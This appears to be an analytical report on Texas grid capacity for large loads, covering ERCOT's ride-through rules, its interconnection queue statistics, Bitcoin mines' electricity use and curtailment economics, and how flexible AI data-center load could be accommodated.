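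ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), on a proposed rule known as NOGRR282, argues that similar events would become larger and more frequent as the loads grew. It adds that many of the losses since October 2022 occurred during ordinary disturbances in which the grid's protection worked as designed. The rule specifies the voltage dips and frequency swings that large computing sites must withstand without disconnecting. *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ERCOT was putting the requirements into effect for both data centers and crypto mines. ERCOT plans a separate proposal for other kinds of large load.

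### ERCOT's 2026 findings

According to ERCOT, the Texas grid can lose up to 3,200 MW of load at once, nearly 4% of the state's record demand. The tolerable loss depends heavily on inertia, the resistance of power stations' heavy spinning parts to changes in speed, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), which covers a meeting of ERCOT's working group for large loads. When fewer power stations with these spinning parts are running, the same loss of load pushes the grid's frequency up faster.

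ERCOT then tested whether a single fault could cause a loss above the limit. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, simulated short circuits at 147 points on the network, all cleared in the normal time. The model contained about 20 GW of large loads, including eight planned sites totaling about 3.9 GW that wanted to start drawing power before July 2026. It identified four groups of sites in which a fault could disconnect far more than 3,200 MW:

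| Group | Main area | Approved capacity | Load that could disconnect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Central Texas | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW | 89% |
| 2 | North Central Texas | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW | 89% |
| 3 | Far West and West Texas | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW | 94% |
| 4 | Far West and West Texas | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW | 96% |

None of the sites in these four groups met the ride-through requirements of NOGRR282. The groups' approved capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than all the large loads in the study, so some sites must belong to more than one group and the total overstates the problem. Each group matters separately because a single fault would affect one area.

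The simulation also assumed that every site drew its full approved power, but real use is much lower. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), a notice sent to companies in the Texas market on 26 June, confirms the 3,200 MW threshold and reports that all four groups were operating below it. It warns that if a group exceeds the threshold, or is expected to, ERCOT may impose an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), which operators set where a breach could destabilize the wider grid. A week earlier, *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) said that ERCOT was tracking each group's consumption and drawing up mitigation plans with the transmission utilities.

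Since February 2026, every planned large load has had to pass a quarterly stability study before it can ask to draw power for the first time. A site that wanted to start between October and December 2026 had to meet the study's entry requirements before 1 May, at least five months ahead, and ERCOT was to finish the study by 31 July. If the study shows that a new site could push a possible loss above 3,200 MW, ERCOT lets the site start only under an operating limit. Whinstone did not have to pass such a study when it started its first machines at Rockdale in 2020.

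### The limit on the group that includes Corsicana

Corsicana belongs to one of the groups that ERCOT monitors. According to EconoTimes' *ERCOT Plan Could Restrict Riot's Texas Bitcoin Mine* (2026), the group's mitigation plan starts to apply controls when the sites' combined demand reaches about 2,500 MW, which gives operators time to act before demand nears the group's 2,720 MW ceiling. ERCOT's June notice confirms the 3,200 MW threshold but not the two lower figures, which come from the EconoTimes report.

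They are plausible, however. The ceiling is exactly 85% of the threshold, which suggests a safety margin of 15%. Cheng's presentation offers another possible explanation. A site that could ride through a dip may still lose power if the fault cuts its line. ERCOT's preliminary method subtracts such a site's demand from the group's limit if that demand is below 1,000 MW. A 480 MW site would lower a limit of 3,200 MW to 2,720 MW.

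The group was well below these levels in September 2026, when its highest simultaneous demand was 1,615 MW, about 30% of the 5,465 MW that ERCOT had approved for its members. That approved total matches none of the four groups in Cheng's May study, so ERCOT has probably redrawn the group since then. Riot's quarterly report, signed on 4 November, stated that the plan had not been activated.

The sites have little room to grow compared with their approved capacity. The group could add about 885 MW to its September peak before the controls begin and 1,105 MW before it reaches the ceiling. If Corsicana alone grew from 400 MW to its full 1,000 MW, using new equipment that cannot ride through a dip, the other sites could add only 285 MW before the controls begin, although they would still have about 3,250 MW of approved capacity not yet in use. At the ceiling, the members could draw only half of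 their combined approved capacity.

When the group nears its limit, each transmission utility must keep its sites at or below their assigned maximums. ERCOT calculates each site's share from its recent consumption, so a neighbor that increases its use can reduce what Corsicana may draw, even if Corsicana's demand is unchanged. In August 2026, Riot Platforms (2026) described its multi-gigawatt power capacity as "already fully approved and energized". Approval lets a site connect to the grid, but under a group limit it does not guarantee the full amount at every hour.

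How much the limit restricts the group will depend on the equipment at its sites. Riot's existing mine at Corsicana is exempt from the new ride-through requirements, so it can keep running unchanged, but it still counts toward the group's possible loss. Replacing it with AI computers that can ride through a dip would remove most of that load from the count, and batteries or better power supplies would do the same for the neighboring sites. The group could then use much more of its approved capacity without new transmission lines. The AI developer that leased Corsicana could bear most of the cost of a restriction, because it pays rent on the full 910 MW of critical IT load however much it uses.

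## Texas totals from 2022 to 2026, requested, approved and running

Riot's two mines have a combined 1,100 MW of developed capacity, equal to more than a quarter of the load that ERCOT measured at all its approved large sites in March 2026. ERCOT staff have tracked such sites since 2022 and regularly publish slide decks with statewide totals for how much power developers requested, how much ERCOT approved and how much the sites used.

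| Date | Queue | Approved to energize | Simultaneous observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 17.4 GW | – | – |
| May 2023 | 41.8 GW | 2,620 MW | 1,801 MW |
| May 2024 | 41.5 GW | 4,479 MW | 2,610 MW |
| September 2024 | – | 5,496 MW | 2,815 MW |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | – | – |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 7,502 MW | – |
| February 2026 | – | 8,876 MW | 3,846 MW |
| March 2026 | – | 9,042 MW | 3,801 MW |
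| July to early August 2026 | 474 GW | 9,456 MW | – |

*Large Load Interconnection Status* (Neel, 2024) charts the queue from April 2022, and *Large Load Interconnection Status & Analytics Update* (Neel, 2024) extends all three series to May 2024. The September 2024 row comes from ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2024). The next two queue totals come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the last comes from *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

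The March 2026 row needs a correction because ERCOT labeled the readings "March 2025" in a deck dated 13 March 2026. The previous deck, dated 25 February 2026, has the same kind of error, with readings labeled "February 2025". ERCOT had approved only 7,502 MW by November 2025, so it cannot have approved 9,042 MW by the previous March.

### Growth in running load

The simultaneous peak is the most load ERCOT has served at these sites at one moment. It rose by 809 MW in the year to May 2024. Over the next 22 months it rose by another 1,191 MW, or about 650 MW a year.

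The 2023 and 2024 figures are all-time records, while those in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) are the highest readings within a single month. This makes only a small difference to the comparison. The record rose from 1,795 MW to 1,801 MW between the April and May 2023 decks, and from 2,538 MW to 2,610 MW between the March and May 2024 decks. Sites had therefore set both records only weeks before ERCOT reported them, so each is close to a monthly reading.

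March 2026 was also a fairly low month. ERCOT's overviews since then give only the non-simultaneous peak, which is the sum of each site's maximum for the month. It was 3,883 MW in March and 4,370 MW in July (ERCOT, 2026). In February and March the simultaneous peak was 96% to 98% of the non-simultaneous one. If the same ratio held in July, the simultaneous peak was about 4,240 MW, and growth since May 2024 was about 750 MW a year.

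A different ERCOT measure gives twice that rate. The "observed energized" total adds up the highest load each site has ever drawn. It rose from 2,902 MW in May 2024 to 5.9 GW in the April 2026 newsletter (ERCOT, 2026), or about 1.6 GW a year. The total doesn't fall when a mine shuts down or removes machines, so it overstates how much power sites use now. The lower rates better describe what the grid had to supply.

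Growth may have been a little faster before ERCOT's series began. Texas had about 11% of American mining at the end of 2021, or roughly 500 MW by the hashrate method used above for the move out of China. By April 2023 ERCOT was measuring 1,795 MW at large sites. That suggests growth of about 1 GW a year just after China's ban, but the two estimates count different sites and the location data behind the first are weak.

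Large computing and industrial sites in Texas added between 0.65 and 1.6 GW of running load a year, depending on the measure. These figures combine the work of many developers building at once, in the state where American mining was most concentrated.

### Why approved load sits unused

From May 2024 to March 2026, ERCOT's total approved load rose by about 2.5 GW a year, nearly four times the growth in peak simultaneous use. The peak was 69% of approved load in May 2023, 58% a year later and 42% in March 2026. The March 2026 peak of 3,801 MW was still below the 4,479 MW that ERCOT had approved by December 2023.

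The gap between approvals and use is clearest in recent months. Approvals rose by 1.4 GW between October 2025 and June 2026, but use did not rise. The non-simultaneous monthly peak was 4,126 MW in October (ERCOT, 2025) and 3,966 MW in June (ERCOT, 2026). It then rose by about 400 MW in July.

Much of the approved but unused load belongs to sites that are still adding load, since ERCOT approves a site before it first draws power. Before approving a site, ERCOT confirms that its computer model and remote metering are in place, however little power the site will draw at first. Riot describes the full gigawatt at Corsicana as approved, but had built only 400 MW of it. If ERCOT counts the site the same way, Corsicana accounts for 600 MW of the unused load.

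The breakdown for May 2024 fits this explanation. Co-located large loads, which share a power station's connection to the grid, had drawn 1,066 MW of their 1,075 MW of approved load, while standalone sites had drawn only 1,836 MW of 3,404 MW. Approved totals for both kinds had not changed since January, but the standalone sites' combined record draw had risen by 209 MW, as it would if their owners were still installing machines. Sites in the West Texas pricing zone had used 52% of their approved load, compared with 87% elsewhere.

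In April 2026, about 3.2 GW of approved load had never run, and another 5.9 GW had run at some time. ERCOT (2026) recorded a monthly peak of only 4,145 MW in May, so about 1.8 GW had been in use before but not that month. Switching off for a few hours when power was expensive cannot explain this, because a site that ran at full power even briefly in May would still register its full load. More likely causes are mines closing, owners removing old machines after the April 2024 cut in the Bitcoin reward, and owners emptying buildings to convert them to AI. ERCOT does not identify the sites, so the size of each cause is unknown.

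Operating limits like the one on Corsicana's group may restrict electricity use later, but they account for little of the gap so far, because that group was still well below its limit in September 2026.

About 5 GW was approved but idle in July 2026, so a shortage of approvals did not limit total running load. An individual developer could still be held up waiting for approval, since one company normally cannot use another's unused approval. This helps explain why AI companies have wanted to lease mining sites.

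### Why running load divided by the queue misleads

lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, from an unofficial site that compiles ERCOT's decks, calculates that only 0.9% of the requested load is operating. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a poor estimate of how many requests succeed.

Most of the requests are too new to have led to any running load. The queue grew from 41.5 GW in May 2024 to 474 GW in August 2026, so at least 90% of it arrived after May 2024. The Corsicana mine took two years from announcement to first power. In March 2026 ERCOT was still processing 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW, some for sites that would open as late as 2036. Dividing the load running in March by a queue that includes these submissions counts projects as failures before anyone could have built them.

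Part of the growth in ERCOT's queue comes from including projects with later opening dates. Until July 2024 the queue covered projects due to open by the end of 2027. ERCOT then extended it to 2028, and by April 2026 it ran to 2033.

Many requests are also weak, and some may be duplicates of the kind found in the queues for power plants. In April 2026, ERCOT did not yet have enough information to start reviewing 321 GW of the 446 GW requested. *Large Load Update* (Henry) reported 80 projects of more than 1 GW each when the queue was just over 200 GW. In *Large Loads in ERCOT* (2025), Springer, who managed grid connections at ERCOT, listed deciding when a project is "real" enough to include in other studies as one of the planning problems. By September 2026, ERCOT had conditionally placed only 66.4 GW in the top tier of its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large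 Loads*.

Following one group of requests to its deadline gives a fairer test. By September 2024, projects totaling about 26,500 MW had applied to be operating by the end of 2025, according to EIA. More than 12,000 MW of that was still under review, and EIA considered it unlikely to open in time. In November 2025, ERCOT's approved total was 7,502 MW, and ERCOT (2025) measured a monthly peak of 3,960 MW. By about the deadline, then, at most 28% of the requested load had been approved and at most 15% was running. Some of the rest will open late, so the 15% reflects how much load started on time more than how much will eventually run.

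Projects also drop out after their planning studies are approved. In January 2024 the load with approved studies fell from 10,751 MW to 9,327 MW because utilities told ERCOT that several projects had been canceled or indefinitely delayed. The total had recovered to 10,288 MW by May. Approvals to energize rose by about 4.6 GW over the next two years, so probably less than half of the 10,288 MW had been approved to energize by spring 2026.

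EIA's forecast that large sites in Texas would use 54 million MWh in 2025 was too high for similar reasons. It was based on 9,500 MW of approvals, a level ERCOT had still not quite reached in July 2026. Even if the sites had run at the October peak of 4,126 MW all year, they would have used only about 36 million MWh, close to the 37 million MWh in EIA's low-growth scenario. EIA also assumed that sites draw 65% of their approved load on average. That figure may have come from a peak, since the non-simultaneous record of 2,902 MW in May 2024 was also 65% of the 4,479 MW approved at the time.

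### The 27 GW figure for Bitcoin mining

According to S&P Global (2023), miners had sent ERCOT interconnection requests totaling 27 GW by 2026, at a time when about 2 GW of mining was running in Texas. The total circulated in mid-2022 as ERCOT's forecast, and many readers mistook it for a prediction that developers would build everything they had requested.

Taken as a forecast, the 27 GW figure was far too high. The March 2026 peak for all large loads in ERCOT's count was 3.8 GW, or 14% of 27 GW, and the all-time total was 5.9 GW, or 22%. Bitcoin mining's share is lower because some of the sites are not mines. Growing from 2 GW to 27 GW in four years would have required more than 6 GW of new load a year, nearly four times the fastest growth that ERCOT's figures support.

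At a conference in February 2023, Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics predicted that most of the miners' requests would come to nothing, particularly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Jesse Peltan, whose company was developing a mine in West Texas, argued that the worldwide Bitcoin market would not grow large enough to stabilize the Texas grid. By the Cambridge estimate, the whole Bitcoin network was then using about 14 GW, so the requests in Texas alone were for almost twice as much power as miners were using worldwide.

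Mining revenue limits how much power miners can use, whatever the grid's capacity. At the March 2026 Bitcoin price, 27 GW is about what all the world's miners could run if they spent their entire block reward on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners could not have paid for all the power they requested in Texas, so the gap between requested and running load is only weak evidence that the grid could not have connected it. AI companies do not share a fixed daily reward, so this limit does not apply to them.

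ERCOT's forecasts still depend heavily on how much power developers request. Its preliminary long-term forecast, filed in April 2026, projected about 368 GW of total demand by 2032, more than four times the record at the time. ERCOT said actual growth would probably be lower.

### Mining's share of the Texas totals

ERCOT's monthly readings combine mines with other large sites, so the mining share has to be estimated from other evidence. Mines accounted for nearly all of the combined load in the early years. The Congressional Research Service attributes 3% of Texas's 2022 peak demand to mining, which would be about 2.4 GW of a roughly 80 GW peak. That is somewhat more than ERCOT measured at its approved large loads in April 2023, possibly because some mines were too small for ERCOT to count.

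The mining total for 2024 is less certain. Bisnow's *Texas Leaders Sour On Bitcoin Mining* quotes the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, which reported more than 2,900 MW of energized mining in the state, with about 90 MW added each month. ERCOT's figure for all large loads that May was 2,902 MW, so either nearly every large load was a mine or the council described ERCOT's whole total as mining. ERCOT's total had risen somewhat more slowly than the council's rate, by about 70 MW a month over the previous year.

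Mining has shrunk to a small part of the queue. At the end of 2025, data centers made up 72.9% of the 226 GW requested, crypto mines 8.8% and sites combining the two 1.2%, according to Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*. Mining alone therefore accounted for about 20 GW, less than the 27 GW of 2022, even though the total queue had grown many times over. Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, reported that data centers made up almost 90% by June 2026. Some of the shift may be relabeling, since a miner with a grid connection and a plan to host AI can file as a data center.

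Bitcoin mining at Texas sites of 75 MW or more used less than about 4.2 GW at its July 2026 peak. The data support only this upper limit, and actual use could be well below it if AI data centers account for much of the load added since 2024.

ERCOT's count leaves out some mines. The threshold in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) applies to single sites, so a company with five separate 50 MW mines does not appear. The count also excludes mines that run on their own gas wells without a grid connection. ERCOT already listed 1,724 MW as approved in October 2022, which suggests that it added at least some sites that had connected before its program began in mid-2022. It is unclear whether the total includes all the capacity at Rockdale.

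### EIA's national estimate

No one meters Bitcoin mining's electricity use across the United States. The best-known official estimate is from EIA, which reported in February 2024 that it had identified 137 mines in 21 states. The 101 mines whose capacity it could determine totaled 10,275 MW. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines, most of them in Texas, Georgia and New York.

One of EIA's two methods started from the Cambridge estimate that Bitcoin mining worldwide used 67 to 240 million MWh in 2023, with a central value of about 120 million. EIA multiplied this range by the 37.8% American share of the network's computing power, which gave 25 to 91 million MWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity consumption.

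The range is wide because no one knows which machines miners use. The low end assumes every miner runs the most efficient model available, and the high end assumes every miner runs the least efficient model that still makes money. The American share was also out of date because it came from January 2022.

The other method was to add up individual sites. If all 101 mines ran at their maximum for a full year, they would use 90 million MWh (10,275 × 8,760), almost exactly the top of the first range. But mines rarely run at full capacity all year, so the match is only weak confirmation. The central Cambridge estimate gives an average draw of about 5.2 GW for the United States, half of the capacity that EIA found. The gap was similar in Texas, where by January 2024 ERCOT had approved 4,479 MW of large loads and measured a simultaneous peak of 2,349 MW, or 52% of the approved total. The 10.3 GW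 is therefore best read as the capacity of the sites, like ERCOT's approved total, with actual use perhaps half as large. It also omits 36 mines that EIA could not size.

EIA tried to replace these estimates with measurements. In January 2024 it obtained emergency clearance from the White House budget office to run a mandatory survey of commercial miners without the usual public comment period. It cited the rising Bitcoin price and the strain of cold weather on power grids as reasons for the urgency. The Texas Blockchain Council and Riot sued in federal court in Texas in February, arguing that there was no emergency and that the agency had broken the law on collecting information from the public. The judge temporarily blocked the survey. By the start of March EIA had agreed to drop it, destroy any answers it had received and start again with a comment period.

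The survey ended over procedure, before any court had ruled on whether EIA may collect the data. Two bills in the 119th Congress, which began in 2025, would address how often the government collects electricity data from mines and data centers and what data it requests. They are the Clean Cloud Act and the Data Center Transparency Act.

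## How miners behave when power is scarce

Mines draw less power than they could partly because owners switch their machines off for a few hours at a time. In Texas they do this most on hot summer afternoons, when the grid has the least power to spare. AI companies would find this hard to copy because an idle AI site loses far more income per hour than an idle mine.

### The break-even power price

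Miners quote their income as "hashprice", the dollars a day that one petahash per second (PH/s, or 1,000 terahashes per second) earns. If a machine uses 20 joules per terahash, 1 PH/s draws 20 kilowatts, which is 480 kilowatt-hours (0.48 MWh) a day. Dividing the day's income by the day's energy gives the power price at which mining stops paying:

Break-even price ($/MWh) = hashprice ÷ (0.024 × efficiency in J/TH)

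At a hashprice of $50, a miner whose machines use 20 J/TH breaks even at a power price of about $104 per MWh. Hashprice was $51 in late September 2025, which Hashrate Index (2025) reported was at or near break-even for many miners. By 30 November 2026 it had fallen by half, to about $25.7, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained*. Riot's machines averaged 20.5 J/TH, according to Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces November 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025), which gives a break-even power price of about $52 per MWh at that hashprice.

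| Date | Hashprice ($ per PH/s per day) | Break-even at 20.5 J/TH | Break-even at 30 J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | $51.00 | $104 per MWh | $71 per MWh |
| Start of August 2026 | $31.63 | $64 per MWh | $44 per MWh |
| End of August 2026 | $39.33 | $80 per MWh | $55 per MWh |
| 30 November 2026 | $25.70 | $52 per MWh | $36 per MWh |

The August figures, from *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026), show that the switch-off point can move by $15 in a month. The last column is for an older machine, such as an Antminer S19j Pro. Cooling lowers every figure a little because it uses power without earning bitcoin.

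Riot reported an all-in power cost of $40 per MWh in November 2025. At that cost and the hashprice of a year later, its average machine would have cleared about $12 per MWh, and a 30 J/TH machine would have lost money around the clock. Owners of such machines gain nothing by switching them off for an afternoon and back on at night. Many had already unplugged them, according to Bloomberg's *Bitcoin Miners Hammered Again as Price Rout Squeezes Margins*, and the network's hashrate was 8% below its level a year earlier, the first annual fall since China's ban. Unplugging may also explain why some Texas load that had previously run was missing from ERCOT's readings in May 2026.

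The formula gives the right switch-off point for a miner that pays the hourly market price. It also works for one that bought power in advance at a fixed price and may sell it back to the market, because using that power means giving up the revenue from selling it. A miner with a fixed price and no right to resell has no reason to stop when the market price jumps.

### The same calculation for AI computers

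For a rented AI chip, the equivalent break-even is the hourly rental price divided by the chip's power draw in megawatts. Using Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure of 1.4 kilowatts of site power for each Nvidia H100, each dollar of hourly rent equals about $714 per MWh, so a chip that rents for $2 an hour earns about $1,430 per MWh. An owner needs $1,000 per MWh, or $1.40 an hour, to recover the cost of an H100 cluster over four years. That is about 19 times what Riot's average mining machine would have earned per MWh at the end of November 2026.

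Rents for sites are also high. The AI developer that leased Corsicana will pay Riot Platforms an average of about $1.8 billion a year for 910 MW of critical IT load. If the computers run at all hours, that is $226 per MWh (1.8 billion ÷ (910 × 8,760)), excluding electricity and computers. The rent is fixed, so it doesn't affect whether to stop for an hour. But a company that agrees to pay that much for the site alone evidently expects to earn several times as much per MWh as a miner does.

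An AI company would still have a reason to stop in the most extreme hours. The Texas price reached about $4,000 per MWh on 11 August 2023, well above what an H100 earns per MWh at any of these rental prices. Such hours are rare, though, and the formula leaves out the drawbacks of stopping, such as having to restart a training run or pay penalties to customers whose service fails.

### Three reasons to switch off in Texas

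Miners who pay the hourly electricity price, or can resell power at it, gain by switching off whenever that price is above their break-even price. Prices in Texas are usually moderate but occasionally very high, so most of the gain comes from a few hours.

ERCOT also pays large customers to be ready to cut their power use. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (Menati, Lee and Xie, 2022) describes two such programs. In Responsive Reserve Service, relays disconnect the customer automatically if the grid's frequency drops too low, or the customer cuts its load within ten minutes of a request. ERCOT bought about 1,560 MW of this service at an average of $11.27 per megawatt for each hour held ready. Emergency Response Service, the last reserve ERCOT uses before ordering blackouts, paid $6.03.

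A mine collects these payments while its machines run, and loses mining income only when ERCOT calls on it. Menati and colleagues express the gain per megawatt-hour as p − d × r, where p is the payment, d is the share of hours in which ERCOT calls, and r is the mining income lost, minus the cost of power. In their example, a miner uses 143 MWh to produce a bitcoin worth $25,000, earning about $175 per MWh. If power costs $40 per MWh, r is $135, so a payment of $11.27 exceeds the lost income as long as ERCOT calls in fewer than about 8% of hours. At that rate, a 100 MW mine that ERCOT never called would collect $9.9 million a year. At the late-2026 figures above, r is only about $12, so the same payment would nearly equal the mine's income after power costs.

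In this model, the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the load a miner commits, so the best choice is to commit the whole mine to the most profitable program or to commit nothing. In practice, ERCOT's calls are hard to predict, which gives miners a reason to hold back some load.

**Coincident peak charges.** Texas recovers the cost of its transmission network largely through the 4CP charge, which depends on how much power a customer uses in the system's highest 15-minute interval in each of June, July, August and September. Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, work out the charge for a 500 MW mine that runs at full load through all four, using the rate of Oncor, a Texas transmission utility:

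500 MW × 1,000 kW per MW × $4.96 per kW per month × 12 months = $29.76 million a year

A mine that is off during those four intervals avoids the whole charge. One megawatt running through four quarter-hours uses 1 MWh, so the charge is $59,520 for that megawatt-hour, far more than a miner or an AI company could earn from it.

Nobody knows which intervals will count until the month is over. The peaks usually fall between 4 and 6 p.m., so a cautious miner could shut down for those two hours every day from June to September, 244 hours in all. At $52 of bitcoin per MWh, this would cost at most $12,700 per megawatt and save $59,520. An AI site earning $1,000 per MWh would lose $244,000 by doing the same. To save money, it would have to avoid all four peaks with no more than about 60 hours of shutdown, or about seven afternoons a month. Alternatively, it could run on batteries or its own generators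 during the likely peak hours.

Other customers were cutting their load to avoid 4CP charges before miners did. When Menati and colleagues wrote, ERCOT estimated that customers could cut up to 2,800 MW this way, almost twice the roughly 1,500 MW of mining in Texas at the time. Factories and other large customers must have accounted for much of that potential reduction.

### Evidence from the summer of 2022

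Majumder and colleagues tested which of these incentives miners respond to. They obtained hourly electricity use for the large mines in one of ERCOT's pricing zones from spring to October 2022, when the mines used 371 MW on average. The data combined all of these mines with a little unrelated load, so the researchers could not tell one mine from another. They removed the upward trend caused by new machines and compared what remained with power prices, temperature, total ERCOT demand and Bitcoin's price movements.

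Mining load tended to fall as ERCOT's day-ahead prices, which are set for each hour of the following day, rose. The correlation was −0.42 between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer and −0.29 outside summer. Day-ahead prices alone account for about 18% of the variation in load during those summer hours, so miners clearly respond to prices, but a grid operator could not predict their load from prices alone.

In June and September, miners cut their load as sharply as they did in July, even though day-ahead prices were not especially high. The best predictor of their behavior in those months was how much power all of ERCOT had used the day before. Miners trying to guess whether a given day will set the monthly peak would look at that figure, so 4CP charges are the most likely reason for the cuts.

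The researchers found no short-run link between mining load and the Bitcoin price. They used the Relative Strength Index, a traders' measure of how fast a price has been moving, rather than the price itself, because the price was falling in 2022 while new mines were opening. They calculated the index over 7, 14 and 21 days, and none of the three versions had a significant relationship with daily consumption.

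The break-even formula may explain this. Power in the sample averaged about $65 to $68 per MWh. If miners earned about $175 per MWh, as in the 2022 example, a 30% fall in the Bitcoin price would have lowered their break-even only to about $122. Most hours would still have been profitable, so miners had little reason to change their behavior. With a break-even of about $52, the same fall would make many ordinary hours unprofitable, so a study of 2026 data might well find a link.

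The statistical model's predictions for summer, the season that matters most, were off by 64% on average, even after the researchers added a term for the mines' recent consumption. Part of this error may arise because percentage errors grow very large when a mine is nearly off and the model predicts some load.

### Riot in August 2023

Texas had a long heat wave in August 2023, and Riot, whose mining was then all at Rockdale, cut its power use by more than 95% in periods of peak demand. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) gives the results:

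| | July 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mined | 410 | 333 |
| Average sale price per bitcoin | $30,293 | $28,617 |
| Value of bitcoin mined, at that price | $12.4 million | $9.5 million |
| Credits for reselling contracted power | $6.0 million | $24.2 million |
| Credits from demand-response programs | $1.8 million | $7.4 million |

The two kinds of credit totaled $31.6 million, more than three times the value of the bitcoin Riot mined that month. About three-quarters of the total came from selling power that Riot had bought at lower prices under long-term contracts. Both the credits and the bitcoin are revenue before the cost of the contracted power, which Riot had to pay for whether it used the power for mining or sold it.

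Riot had the same computing power installed in July and August, but mined 77 fewer bitcoin in August, worth about $2.2 million. Its credits rose by $23.8 million. The lost bitcoin are only an approximate measure of what the cuts cost, since Riot had also switched off at times in July and the mining difficulty changed, but the gain was clearly many times larger.

Riot Platforms earned more in credits in August 2023 than in all of 2022. In November 2025 it earned only $2.3 million, although it had more than three times as much computing power as in August 2023. Income from flexibility is therefore a poor basis for financing a new site, because most of it depends on a few weeks of extreme weather, and it also depends on having bought cheap power in advance.

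### Uneven responses and the argument over who pays

Miners respond less reliably when nobody pays them. ERCOT appealed to customers to conserve power in April 2024, and Neel noted in his May 2024 presentation that some large flexible loads did not respond on the morning of 15 April. The response was larger the next morning by about 300 MW, more than a tenth of the highest load ERCOT had then measured at these sites. His chart also marks an estimated "strike price", the power price at which a typical mine would switch off. A mine has no financial reason to answer an appeal unless the market price is above that level or the owner expects a payment.

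The timing of the decision is also a problem for a grid operator. Majumder and colleagues cite ERCOT's observation that large mines adjusted to price from one market interval to the next, but not within an interval. The owners also have to decide at least an hour ahead. ERCOT can rely more on mines registered as "controllable load resources", which it can instruct to raise or lower their consumption. More than 750 MW of mining had registered this way by 2023, well under half of the large-site load running that year.

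Critics object that the public pays for miners' cuts in power use. ERCOT charges the cost of its reserve programs to the companies that sell electricity, which pass it on to their customers. The 4CP charge divides a fixed total, so when a 500 MW mine avoids $29.76 million, other customers pay it. The mines also help create the shortage. Menati and colleagues added mining load at three places in a simulated Texas grid and found that prices rose substantially at peak hours, by amounts that varied widely between counties. Small additions made little difference, larger ones congested the lines, and the largest left no workable way to run the simulated grid.

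Miners reply that they sell power at the market price when it is most needed, as a power station would. Riot claimed that its cuts in power use in August 2023 helped keep consumers from losing service. Miners can also argue that a customer who is off at the peak does not require new transmission lines.

The miners' argument about transmission is reasonable for the main network but weaker for the lines that serve the mine itself, because a utility has to build those for the site's full load, whenever it occurs. A mine that switches off completely at the peak leaves the grid about as well supplied as if the mine had never opened. It improves reliability, as Riot claims, only if its purchases during the rest of the year lead someone to build or keep open a power station that would otherwise not be there. Riot offers no evidence of that, and the simulation could not test it because it used 2020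 generation. The strongest case for flexibility is therefore that it lets a large customer join the grid without making shortages much worse.

### How much load a flexible grid could take

The best-known estimate of what that would allow is from Duke University, and it is the source of the 76 GW figure that Works in Progress cites. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of US peak load. For each area they took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy by which the total exceeded that limit:

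Curtailment rate = sum over all hours of max(0, L + N − P) ÷ (N × hours in the year)

When existing demand and a new load together exceed the seasonal limit, the new load has to give up the excess. If the limit is 85 GW and existing demand is 83 GW, a new load of 5 GW has to give up 3 GW in that hour. The researchers increased the new load until the average curtailment rate over the nine years reached a chosen level.

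| Average curtailment | New load, United States | New load, ERCOT | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 6.5 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 10.0 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 14.7 GW | 366 |

The hour figures are averages across the 22 areas. A rate of 0.25% cuts as much energy as 22 hours of complete shutdown, which is why some accounts say "22 hours a year", but the model spreads the cuts over 85 hours. The average cut lasts 1.7 hours, and the new load keeps at least half of its power in 88% of the affected hours.

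ERCOT's 10 GW at the 0.5% level is only slightly more than the 9.5 GW ERCOT had already approved for large sites by July 2026, and about 2% of its August queue.

Norris and colleagues call the study a first-order estimate and warn that it does not accurately measure how much load the system could take. They left out transmission, so a new site could stay within the regional total and still overload nearby lines. They also left out the limits on how fast power stations can start and change their output. However, they ignored the reserve plants that operators keep beyond the highest expected demand, which would make room for more load.

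A more serious problem is that shortages do not always come when demand is highest. The model compares April demand with the summer peak, so it would require few or no cuts that month, yet ERCOT appealed for conservation in April 2024. Many power stations close for maintenance in spring, which reduces supply. In 2023, Texas demand peaked on 10 August, but the price peaked a day later. Grid operators would therefore need cuts at some hours that the model treats as safe. The nine-year average also hides the bad years, when a site might have to cut several times as much as usual.

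### Whether flexibility shortens time to power

Some utilities and grid operators have started to test whether sites that switch off at peak hours can connect before every upgrade is ready. In March 2022, ERCOT adopted an interim process along these lines for sites that wanted to connect within two years. It also proposed treating controllable loads as flexible in its studies, which could let them connect more megawatts. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, has a pilot program called Flex Connect with the same aim.

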